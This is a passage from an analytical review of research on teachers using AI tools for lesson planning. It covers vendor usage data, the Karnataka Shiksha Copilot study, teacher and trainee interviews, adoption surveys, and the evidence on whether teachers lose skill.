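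The distinction between general and specialised tools is fading. Claude for Teachers can connect to MagicSchool, Diffit and Brisk Teaching, so a teacher can start in a general chat and have a specialised product make the worksheet. Colleague AI has been moving features such as grading into its chat with Claire. The choice of tool may also affect convenience more than quality, since in Chen and colleagues' comparison, MagicSchool and SchoolAI produced plans about as teacher-centred as plain GPT-4's.

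### What the AI companies report

Records from a platform built for schools cover only the teachers who sign up for it. Many more use ordinary chatbots, and only the companies that run those chatbots have the records. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) counts 800,000 messages about lesson planning from teachers between 1 January and 16 July 2026, and 900,000 about report cards and progress reports. OpenAI doesn't say how many teachers sent the messages, how long the conversations were or how it identified teachers.

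OpenAI's analysis counts fewer than 30,000 messages a week about lesson planning. That looks far too low, given that 44 per cent of American science and mathematics teachers reported using ChatGPT in a May 2025 national survey cited by Esbenshade and colleagues. The analysis probably counted only messages that were easy to recognise as a teacher's, so its figures are a poor guide to how much planning happens in ChatGPT.

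Anthropic (2025) gives more detail, but about universities. It analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025, all from accounts with higher-education email addresses, so the sample has no school teachers. Developing curricula accounted for 57 per cent of conversations. For teaching tasks, such as writing materials and practice problems, Anthropic's software classed 77.4 per cent of conversations as collaboration between the user and Claude, and the rest as handing the task over. For grading, it classed 48.9 per cent as handing the task over.

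Those figures suggest that university teachers more often work back and forth with a chatbot on materials than delegate the work to it. One of the 22 professors at Northeastern University who took part in a companion survey wrote that a chatbot needs guidance on what the class has already covered. But Anthropic's filter kept only about 1.5 per cent of the conversations from these accounts, and the company has an interest in showing its customers as thoughtful users. Lecturers also tend to have more freedom over their courses and fewer classes to prepare than school teachers, so the 77.4 per cent shouldn't be applied to school teachers.

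### Shiksha Copilot

The fullest record of how AI lesson plans get from draft to teacher comes from government schools in Karnataka, in southern India. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) follows 1,043 teachers of grades 5 to 10 in 757 schools between December 2024 and March 2025. It uses logs, surveys, and interviews with teachers, the mentors who trained them, and the people who checked the plans. Many of the schools had few computers and too few staff.

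The developers split the state's science, mathematics, social science and English textbooks into short passages and stored them by chapter for retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafted learning objectives, and 23 curators, who were experienced teachers and student teachers, corrected them. The model used the corrected objectives and the retrieved passages to write a lesson plan in the five-step format that the state requires (engage, explore, explain, elaborate, evaluate), and curators checked the plan. A second model translated it into Kannada, the state's main language, and Kannada-speaking curators checked the translation. Teachers could open the plan and make their own copy only after these checks.

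The curators edited only 314 of the 7,744 blocks of text in the English plans (4.1 per cent), and about 70 per cent of those edits concerned formatting. Most of the rest clarified explanations or corrected errors, often wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Edit rates varied more between curators than between subjects, from one curator who changed nothing to one who changed about 17 per cent of blocks, so a low rate partly reflects how strict the reviewer was.

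Curators did more of their important work on the learning objectives, before the model wrote the lesson plan. They found the model's objectives superficial and often rewrote them heavily. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the draft objectives covered only basic definitions and left out types of mirror and how images form. Once a curator had fixed the objectives, the plan usually needed few changes. One curator thought that correcting the objectives required an expert, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the remaining faults in the plan. Even when a tool gives the model a textbook, the model can write objectives that are too basic, so it helps to have someone correct them before the model writes the activities, as Aila and LessonPlanner also allow.

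In the 26 Kannada plans that Dennison and colleagues analysed, by contrast, curators edited 94.4 per cent of the blocks, nearly always because of the language. The translation was often too literal, and long sentences became incoherent. The model used a word for spectacles where the lesson meant mirrors, confused the terms for multiplication and symmetry with similar words, and left English words in Kannada sentences. Errors like these would make a worksheet hard to follow even for pupils who could understand the science.

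The system wrote the plans in English and then translated them into Kannada with a small model. A 2026 model that wrote directly in Kannada might do better, but nobody has tested that here. Teachers who used the corrected Kannada versions still rated them slightly lower than the English plans (81 per cent "very good" against 87 per cent).

Teachers made about 5,500 copies of plans on the platform and changed 85 of them, or 1.5 per cent. This count misses the changes they described in interviews, where they said that they adapted plans in their heads and drew on training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. Experienced teachers did more of this, while newer teachers kept closer to the text. We would expect this from Clark and Peterson's review and Shulman's account.

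The low figure also has practical explanations. Officials require every teacher to submit written lesson plans, and many teachers used the tool mainly because it produced an acceptable document, which they had little reason to polish if it was only going into a file. Nearly 88 per cent of teachers used the tool on a phone, where editing a long text is awkward, and only 146 "power users" could ask the AI to make changes for them. About 61 per cent of users logged in on only one day and generated whatever plans they wanted for the ten-week term. A plan made in January for a lesson in March can't take account of what pupils misunderstood in February unless the teacher changes it later, in her head or on paper.

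Dennison and colleagues didn't watch the lessons, so their findings on how much teachers adapted plans in their heads rely on 22 teachers' own accounts. Those accounts also show where the plans fell short. Material labelled for beginners assumed number skills that some grade 6 pupils lacked. Activities such as treasure hunts recurred, partly because the developers wanted ideas that needed no equipment. Curators saw the repetition as a weakness, but teachers mostly didn't mind. A science teacher wanted pictures in lessons on processes such as photosynthesis. Examples from Karnataka, such as iron rusting faster in the salty air of the coast, were popular, although an example from one end of the state could mean little to pupils at the other.

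Teachers reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning after three months. More active users reported saving more time (2.64 hours) than less active ones (1.5 hours). Most could produce the required document in under 15 minutes, instead of 45 to 90. Much of the saving was therefore on paperwork, which is a relief to teachers, but we can learn little from it about the planning that benefits pupils.

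The study had no comparison group, and only 406 teachers answered both surveys. Power users made up 24 per cent of those who answered but 14 per cent of all the teachers, so the sample over-represents the keenest users. The time saved also varied so widely that many teachers probably saved none. The two-hour saving is weaker evidence than the 49-minute saving in the Aila trial.

Teachers made little use of the chat features. Power users opened the two chatbots a total of 193 times and exchanged about two messages each time, mostly to get test questions. Teachers did like being able to ask about a lesson without first explaining it, as they would have to in an ordinary chatbot. When the plan is curated, teachers may need less conversation with the chatbot, because the curators have already done some of the revising that a teacher with plain ChatGPT would have to do herself.

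### What the records leave out

In Karnataka, teachers make many of their changes outside the tool, so its logs can be badly misleading about editing. Researchers can avoid this problem if they also see the final version. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) uses records from Tutoria, a platform on which teachers send comments to students. The data pair 1,349 AI drafts with the messages that 117 teachers sent, so every change is visible. A similar study of lesson plans would need the slides and worksheets that teachers used, which few companies can see.

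Logs also do not record why a chat ended. Leiva and colleagues point out that either stopping after one reply or continuing for many may be a sign of success or of frustration. In Tech & Learning's *4 Ways Teachers Are Using AI*, Cynthia Chiong, SchoolAI's principal research scientist, argues that threads are short because teachers already know what they want to teach, and that their use is "not like a one-and-done". This may be true of many teachers, but it is the interpretation one would expect from the company, and the data are equally consistent with tired teachers settling for adequate worksheets.

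Recording teachers as they work gives better evidence than chat logs alone. Walkington and colleagues matched the ChatGPT logs with what their seven teachers said aloud. A teacher might remark that her pupils struggle with fractions and then ask ChatGPT to change the numbers in a problem. The log would show only the request for new numbers, which a researcher could mistake for a cosmetic change. This method is too slow to use with thousands of teachers, but asking a short question when a teacher closes a chat ("Did you get what you needed?") would remove some of the doubt with little effort.

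Counting messages will also become less useful as tools do more by themselves. Anthropic says Claude for Teachers can look at the day's exit tickets at four o'clock every school day and adapt the next day's plan, after the teacher sets up the task once. The log would contain one instruction from her and a plan that changes daily. She would have revised the plan only if she had read the new version and objected to it.

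Each company also has records only of its own product. A teacher with three short threads on SchoolAI might have planned the rest of her week in ChatGPT, so SchoolAI's records would understate her use of AI. In Karnataka, the share of surveyed teachers who had never used ChatGPT fell from over 43 per cent to about 11 per cent during the study, so teachers probably did some of their work with AI outside Shiksha Copilot. The same gap affects conclusions about general and specialised tools, because records from a specialised platform omit everyone who tried it once and went back to a plain chatbot for good.

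Pupil outcomes are the hardest thing to learn from usage logs. Esbenshade and colleagues matched teachers' use of Colleague AI with the autumn and winter test scores of about 12,000 pupils. Three hours of use by a teacher was associated with reading scores 0.025 SD higher, a tiny difference, and there was no detectable link in mathematics. The reading estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level when use is measured in hours, though the evidence is somewhat stronger when it is measured in messages.

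Esbenshade and colleagues controlled for pupils' earlier scores, attendance and need for extra support, but teachers chose whether to use the tool. A well-organised teacher might be both quicker to try new software and better at teaching reading. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with a full year of data. This will make the estimate more precise, but it will still compare teachers who chose the tool with those who didn't.

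## Interviews, surveys and the evidence on lost skill

Usage records do not show what teachers do with a draft after copying it out of the chat window. To find out, researchers have to watch teachers or ask them, and most have asked. The answers bear directly on the fear that teachers will be reduced to writing prompts, but they call for some caution, because few people will tell an interviewer that they printed a worksheet without reading it.

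### Repairing what the tool wrote

Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025), in *When the prompting stops*, interviewed 57 secondary teachers in eight schools, 27 in Australia and 30 in Sweden, who had all used AI tools for work such as planning lessons, making resources or giving feedback. According to Duggan's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material*, the teachers described checking the output, reworking it and sometimes throwing it away. Some called this "tweaking" or "double checking", while others spoke of "going back to using myself only". Many distrusted colleagues who claimed to "lift and shift" AI material straight into their lessons.

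The clearest example came from an Australian Legal Studies teacher who had tried to teach the tool the local course and had given up. In Victoria, the harder exam questions use only a few command words, such as "discuss", "evaluate" and "analyse", but the tool kept writing questions that used other words. Victoria's course also defines the principles of justice in its own way and leaves out rights, which many other countries include.

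A current model with the course document in its prompt would probably get the command words right. Teachers' other complaints may last longer. They said that the text sounded stilted, and that further prompting made it more generic and flat. The second complaint fits the evidence that models often do worse in long conversations.

Much of the repair involved working out how a particular class would respond to a draft, and had little to do with accuracy. Teachers relied on what had worked before and what felt right. Shulman would have recognised this as tailoring a lesson to the pupils in the room. Selwyn and colleagues conclude that teachers do a good deal of work for the AI, and that this hidden labour makes the automation look better than it is. As Mishra (2025) explains in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, their argument builds on Mateescu and Elish's research into self-checkout machines,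 which seem to run themselves only because people keep making up for their faults.

This evidence suggests that the 57 teachers were doing skilled work, not just writing prompts, though the tool had created some of that work. However, as Mishra points out, they were experienced and confident users of AI, and the researchers relied on the teachers' own accounts. If every teacher repaired drafts this thoroughly, it would be hard to explain why science teachers in the English ChatGPT trial saved 25 minutes a week. Those teachers may have repaired less, or a quiz may need less repair than a Legal Studies exam question.

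Repairing a lesson also exercises only part of the skill of designing one. The teacher responds to an idea the tool supplied, so she gets less practice at what Yinger called problem finding, or deciding what the lesson should be about. The interviewees probably learned to spot a bad draft by planning lessons without AI, so their accounts are weak evidence about teachers who will start their careers with it.

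Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn (2026) go further in *Fixing teachers' problems?*, a follow-up based on interviews with Swedish teachers. They argue that nobody can turn teachers' awareness of the situation and unspoken knowledge into training data. Interviews can support the weaker claim that the tools lacked this knowledge at the time. Google's chatbot, for instance, can now read a class's assignments and grades, though it still has no record of which pupils fell out at lunch.

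*Relief or displacement?* (2025) gives a slightly different picture of teachers' control over the tools, based on interviews with 22 teachers in a large American district that had adopted generative AI early. The teachers set their own limits on what they would use it for, depending on district policy, professional norms and their relationships with pupils. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but a teacher who refuses to let AI write her reports can still lose practice at planning if she uses it to plan lessons.

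### Trainees and new teachers

Mishra thinks new teachers are worse off than experts, who fix the AI's drafts, because novices may not notice that anything is wrong. He calls some AI output "curriculum-shaped objects", meaning materials that look like good teaching but lack its substance. He also doubts that more workshops on prompting would help, because novices lack knowledge of the subject, the curriculum and the class.

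Aydin Gunbatar, Tezcan Sirin and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on a small scale in *Exploring the artificial intelligence interaction profiles of participants*. In late 2024 they asked six people in Turkey to plan grade 8 lessons on acids and bases with ChatGPT. The planning form had eight questions for each main idea, including what pupils find hard and how to assess them. Participants underlined everything they had taken from ChatGPT, handed over their chat records, wrote a reflection and joined a 90-minute group interview. The researchers could therefore check what participants said against what they had typed. The participants' names are pseudonyms.

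| Participant | Teaching experience | How they used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy and Zoe | None (final-year trainees) | Took all or almost all of their activities from it |
| Emily | Three months | Took all of her activities from it |
| Teagan | Eight years | Thought through each part herself, then compared ideas with it |
| Carter | Six years | Wrote a plan and asked for criticism |
| Asley | Twelve years, now a professor of science education | Wrote a plan and asked about two specific points |

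The novices' plans had faults that suggest they had not thought the lessons through. Nancy scheduled a computer simulation of pH before defining pH. Zoe copied a list of misconceptions without questioning it. The list included the belief that acids are always hot and bases always cold, a misconception the researchers could not find in the literature. Her plan had no activity to correct any of the misconceptions.

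The experienced participants were more selective. ChatGPT gave Teagan seven misconceptions, and she kept the three or four that seemed reasonable. When Carter asked for criticism of his plan, ChatGPT wrote a new plan instead, so he had to ask again. It then recommended removing a section on the taste of acids and bases, and he did. Asley asked whether some suggestions suited grade 8, and ChatGPT answered that they were too detailed.

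Familiarity with AI did not separate the two groups. Emily was writing a thesis on generative AI in science education and rated her own technical skill at nine out of ten, and Zoe was the only one of the six with formal training in AI. Both still relied on ChatGPT for nearly everything, which supports Mishra's view that teaching knowledge matters more than skill at prompting. But Teagan and Carter didn't check the misconceptions ChatGPT gave them against research either. Only Asley asked for sources, and Teagan accepted some misconceptions that the researchers could not trace.

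Six people are too few to settle whether AI tools weaken teachers' skill. Teagan and Carter were also doctoral students, so their research training may explain their caution just as well as their years in the classroom. Nobody planned a lesson without ChatGPT for comparison, and trainees also put lessons in the wrong order without AI. When Kessner and Kaka compared plans blind, ChatGPT's were clearer than the student teachers', so Nancy may have ended up with a better plan than she would have written alone.

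Aydin Gunbatar and colleagues warn that such reliance could stop trainees from developing their own thinking. The source they cite is a paper on the carbon emissions of cloud computing, so the warning is best read as their own opinion. It is reasonable, but it concerns what trainees will be able to do later, and the study looked at a single piece of planning.

Some trainees do notice faults, including the Malaysian ones whom Chua and colleagues studied. Aydin Gunbatar and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Goodman and others in which trainees wrote plans with AI and then had to evaluate them. Those trainees discussed what the plans lacked and learned to ask more focused questions. The assignment may partly explain why some trainees notice faults and others don't, since being asked for a critique gives them a reason to look for errors. First-year teachers preparing for class have less time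 to look.

### Fifteen teachers in five English primary schools

Carson, Benfield and Anderson (2026), in *Embedding AI in Lesson Planning*, report much more positive results. Over two terms, 15 teachers in one group of English primary schools tried several tools, including ChatGPT and Aila. The teachers' reported planning time fell from 10 hours a week to 4.75, and confidence in planning rose from 50 to 100 per cent. Early-career teachers saved the most time, some of them up to seven hours a week.

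Teachers said the tools mainly spared them from starting with a blank page. One early-career teacher felt less anxious because she could check her own plan against the AI's. This use should protect skill, since she had to write a plan first. A subject leader said that AI "doesn't know my class" and that the value came from how she shaped the output.

The size of the time saving is hard to believe. It is more than six times the 49 minutes that NFER measured in its Aila trial, and longer than the 3.3 hours a week that the trial's comparison group spent on lessons and resources. Carson and colleagues had no comparison group, and two of the three authors work for the trust that runs the schools.

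Some of the figures also look wrong. Carson and colleagues write that all 15 teachers answered both surveys, and that the share who felt consistently able to meet their class's needs rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent. But 37.5 per cent of 15 is between five and six teachers. Perhaps fewer people answered some questions, since three out of eight is exactly 37.5 per cent.

Even if the figures were perfect, confidence would be a poor measure of skill. The teachers had workshops, drop-in clinics and shared collections of prompts and example lessons, and two terms of planning with colleagues might make anyone more confident. A teacher may also feel confident about planning because she knows she can use the tool. Carson and colleagues take the rise in confidence as evidence against deskilling, but they didn't ask anyone to plan a lesson without AI at the end.

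The paper is more convincing about what happened to the time teachers saved. Several said that other duties, such as data entry and moderating assessments, soon filled it. This finding deserves some weight because it went against the researchers' interest in good news.

### How many teachers use AI and how much time they think it saves

Teachers took up AI quickly. RAND, an American research organisation, found that one-quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers in the United States used it for planning or teaching in the 2023–24 school year. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, puts the figure from RAND's 2025 survey at 53 per cent, though the questions may have differed a little.

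The main international source is TALIS, a survey of teachers run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its latest round covered 280,000 teachers in 55 education systems, according to Shields. The OECD (2026) reports that 37 per cent of lower secondary teachers used AI in their job in 2024, and that 57 per cent agreed that it helps to write or improve lesson plans. Some of the teachers who agreed had therefore not used AI for work.

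In England, the National Education Union's *State of education* survey (2026) of 9,408 teachers found that 76 per cent used AI, up from 53 per cent previously, and that 41 per cent used it for lesson planning. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* (2026) puts the figure for lesson planning at 54 per cent, based on data from the survey service Teacher Tapp. By autumn 2025, most teachers in Teacher Tapp's sample used AI every week, and only 12 per cent had never used it. In New Zealand, more than four in five teachers use AI, mainly for planning, according to *Ready or not* (2026), a report by the government's Education Review Office.

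The best-known estimate of the time AI saves teachers comes from Gallup, which surveyed 2,232 American public-school teachers in spring 2025. Those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, which Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* converts into six weeks over a school year. Sixty per cent of teachers had used AI for work that school year, and 32 per cent used it at least weekly. Gallup repeated these two percentages in 2026, but they date from the 2025 survey.

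Gallup asked teachers to estimate the time saved on each task, to the nearest half-hour or so, and then added up the estimates for tasks that didn't overlap. Rounding can inflate these totals. A teacher who saves ten minutes on each of four tasks and rounds each up to half an hour will be counted as saving two hours instead of 40 minutes.

Teachers in the English ChatGPT trial saved 25 minutes a week on classes that took up about five hours of teaching. At the same rate, a teacher with 20 hours of lessons would save about 100 minutes a week, less than a third of Gallup's figure of 5.9 hours. Gallup's total also includes marking and administration, where the savings may be larger, and its weekly users were keener than the average trial participant. Still, the gap is wide enough that 5.9 hours is not a sound basis for planning a timetable.

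Weekly users also reported saving much more time than monthly users. Gallup presents this as a benefit of making the effort to learn to use AI, but teachers who find a tool helpful will use it more often.

Teachers in Wales also consistently told inspectors that AI tools had greatly reduced their workload, including in lesson planning, and many thought their resources had improved (Estyn, *A New Era*, 2025). Neither the inspectors nor Gallup could say whether teachers' own planning had improved or declined, because they asked only about work done with the tools.

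### Pearson and Jensen in New South Wales

Emily Pearson and Ben Jensen of Learning First, a Melbourne education consultancy, reached a much gloomier view in their May 2026 report on AI use in schools. They drew on focus groups and a 2025 survey of almost 3,400 teachers and more than 750 school leaders in New South Wales. Learning First's *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use* (2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents had used AI for work, and about three-quarters of those had used it to develop curriculum resources. That is just over half of all respondents. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, by the Australian policy blogger publicanpolicy, mistakenly gives this share as three-quarters of all the teachers surveyed.

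Pearson and Jensen's report is mostly about pupils' use of AI, but they also warn that teachers who overuse the tools could teach less well. According to Information Age's *Australian students using AI to complete assessments*, the tools tend to favour "activity-first" lessons that don't prioritise the knowledge pupils should gain. Wiggins and McTighe criticised this habit long before chatbots. Trust and colleagues made almost the opposite complaint about the Massachusetts civics plans, which they found had too much recall and too little analysis. Both criticisms can apply to a plan made up of many short activities that each require very little of pupils.

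Jensen told Quarry in *'Get AI out of schools'* that lesson plans made with general tools such as ChatGPT are mostly "pretty low quality". That fits the published research, most of which covers older models. The New South Wales survey asked what teachers do and think, so it is not evidence of the quality of what current models write.

Pearson and Jensen recommend tools built for education, designed with experts and rigorously tested. The Turkish trial is evidence against relying on the first two conditions. Its assistant drew on a database of official curriculum materials, had ready-made settings for tasks such as planning and correcting misconceptions, and came with an hour of training. Only 16 per cent of teachers' conversations used those settings, according to the publicanpolicy blog, and the pupils of lower-performing teachers still did worse. The blog also reports that the researchers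 randomised 85 subject departments rather than individual teachers, which makes it less likely that colleagues shared AI materials across the two groups.

The blog publicanpolicy mainly argues that governments should plan for the median teacher, who will more likely use AI to get a task done. A teacher who understands the curriculum and how pupils learn could probably use it to produce a much better lesson than she would alone, but the blog argues that she isn't typical. Carson and colleagues would reply that schools can change what the median teacher does through training and time with colleagues. Their study is too weak to prove this, but nobody has shown that they are wrong.

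### Official positions on professional judgement

International bodies, ministries and unions nearly all say that AI should support teachers' judgement and leave decisions to them. They differ more on what should follow from this.

The OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* warns that people who outsource tasks to generative AI without pedagogical guidance perform better but don't really learn more. The warning is chiefly about pupils, but it would apply equally well to a trainee teacher who hands in a good plan that ChatGPT wrote and can't write a better one herself the following week. UNESCO's 2024 framework of 15 AI competencies for teachers starts with human agency and accountability, so that teachers stay in charge of decisions about learning.

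Education ministries tend to stress responsibility. England's Department for Education says that the person who produces a document and their organisation are responsible for its quality, whatever tool they used. Australian governments share a framework for generative AI in schools, and NSW Department of Education's *Artificial intelligence in education* describes how New South Wales led the work on it. The framework asks schools to use AI in ways that support teachers' expertise. In New Zealand, ERO found that school leaders and teachers generally hold the same view.

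Unions speak more openly about lost skill. The Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada fears that AI could deskill the profession if new teachers don't get proper support, according to AIhub's *We asked teachers about their experiences with AI in the classroom* (2025). A veteran teacher in Vancouver who felt secure in the fundamentals asked what would happen to beginners' autonomy when algorithms write their lesson plans. The American Federation of Teachers chose to shape the training itself, and in 2025 it announced an academy for teachers with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives the union some influence and also gives the companies a route into classrooms.

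These positions are not evidence that teachers are losing or keeping their skill. They also do little to help a new teacher who is responsible for a plan she doesn't know how to judge, and official advice often doesn't reach her anyway. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American teachers in February and March 2026, 18 per cent had received formal guidance from their school on using AI, 48 per cent had received only informal guidance, and 34 per cent had received none (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*).

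Where guidance exists, it more often encourages teachers to use AI for preparing lessons than for feedback or coaching on their own teaching. Of teachers with guidance on preparing lessons, 53 per cent said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with three in ten of those with guidance on feedback or coaching. Coaching is the use most likely to build the judgement that all these organisations want to protect.

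### What would count as lost skill

A teacher has lost skill if, after using AI for some time, she plans worse without it than she would if she had never used it. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing plans that regular users and similar non-users wrote without AI.

The closest studies measured things other than teachers' loss of skill. The Turkish trial tested pupils while their teachers still had the assistant. Aydin Gunbatar and colleagues examined plans that people wrote with access to ChatGPT. Selwyn and colleagues collected accounts of effort, and Carson and colleagues asked about confidence. Good research on AI in schools is scarce. Walker, Fesler and colleagues write that a Stanford University review found only 20 strong causal papers on the subject published up to September 2025.

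The gap has practical causes. Teachers have had these tools only since late 2022, and skill may take years to fade. Schools and AI companies both want to know how much time teachers save, but few schools would pay to find out what happens when they take the tool away. The test is also getting harder to run. In 2023–24 a researcher could easily have found American teachers who had never planned with AI, but non-users are now a minority in the surveys above and probably differ from other teachers.

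Trainees would be easier to study than experienced teachers. A university could have one group plan with AI for a year and another plan without it, then ask both to plan an unfamiliar topic without AI. This would test whether AI stops trainees from learning to plan, which may be a more serious danger for the profession than experienced teachers losing the skill.

### A measured case from medicine

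A colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, provides the kind of evidence about doctors that is missing for teachers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

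Four centres in Poland introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

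A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, and the doctors were experts. But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have had less time for each patient. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the rate before the software arrived. Lost skill alone wouldn't explain that, unless the software helped little. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

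Planning a lesson is a different kind of task from spotting growths. A doctor looks for the same thing many times a day, and a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. She may miss one because she has got used to waiting for the software to mark it, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software. A teacher has to decide what her pupils need and build a lesson around it, and two good teachers will produce different plans. She also sees how the lesson goes and can learn from it, whereas a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out.

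Most teachers use AI for only some of their lessons, but if the Polish result does reflect lost skill, this may protect them less than expected. Nearly half of the examinations after the software arrived took place without AI, and the detection rate still fell.

Schools could use the same study design even if the result doesn't apply to teachers. A department could plan without AI in randomly chosen weeks, and outside teachers could score those plans against ones from before the department adopted the tool. The Polish researchers could compare detection rates, which doctors routinely use to measure quality. Schools have no such measure for lesson plans, so the scorers would first have to agree on what a good plan looks like, which the experts who scored published science units often failed to do.
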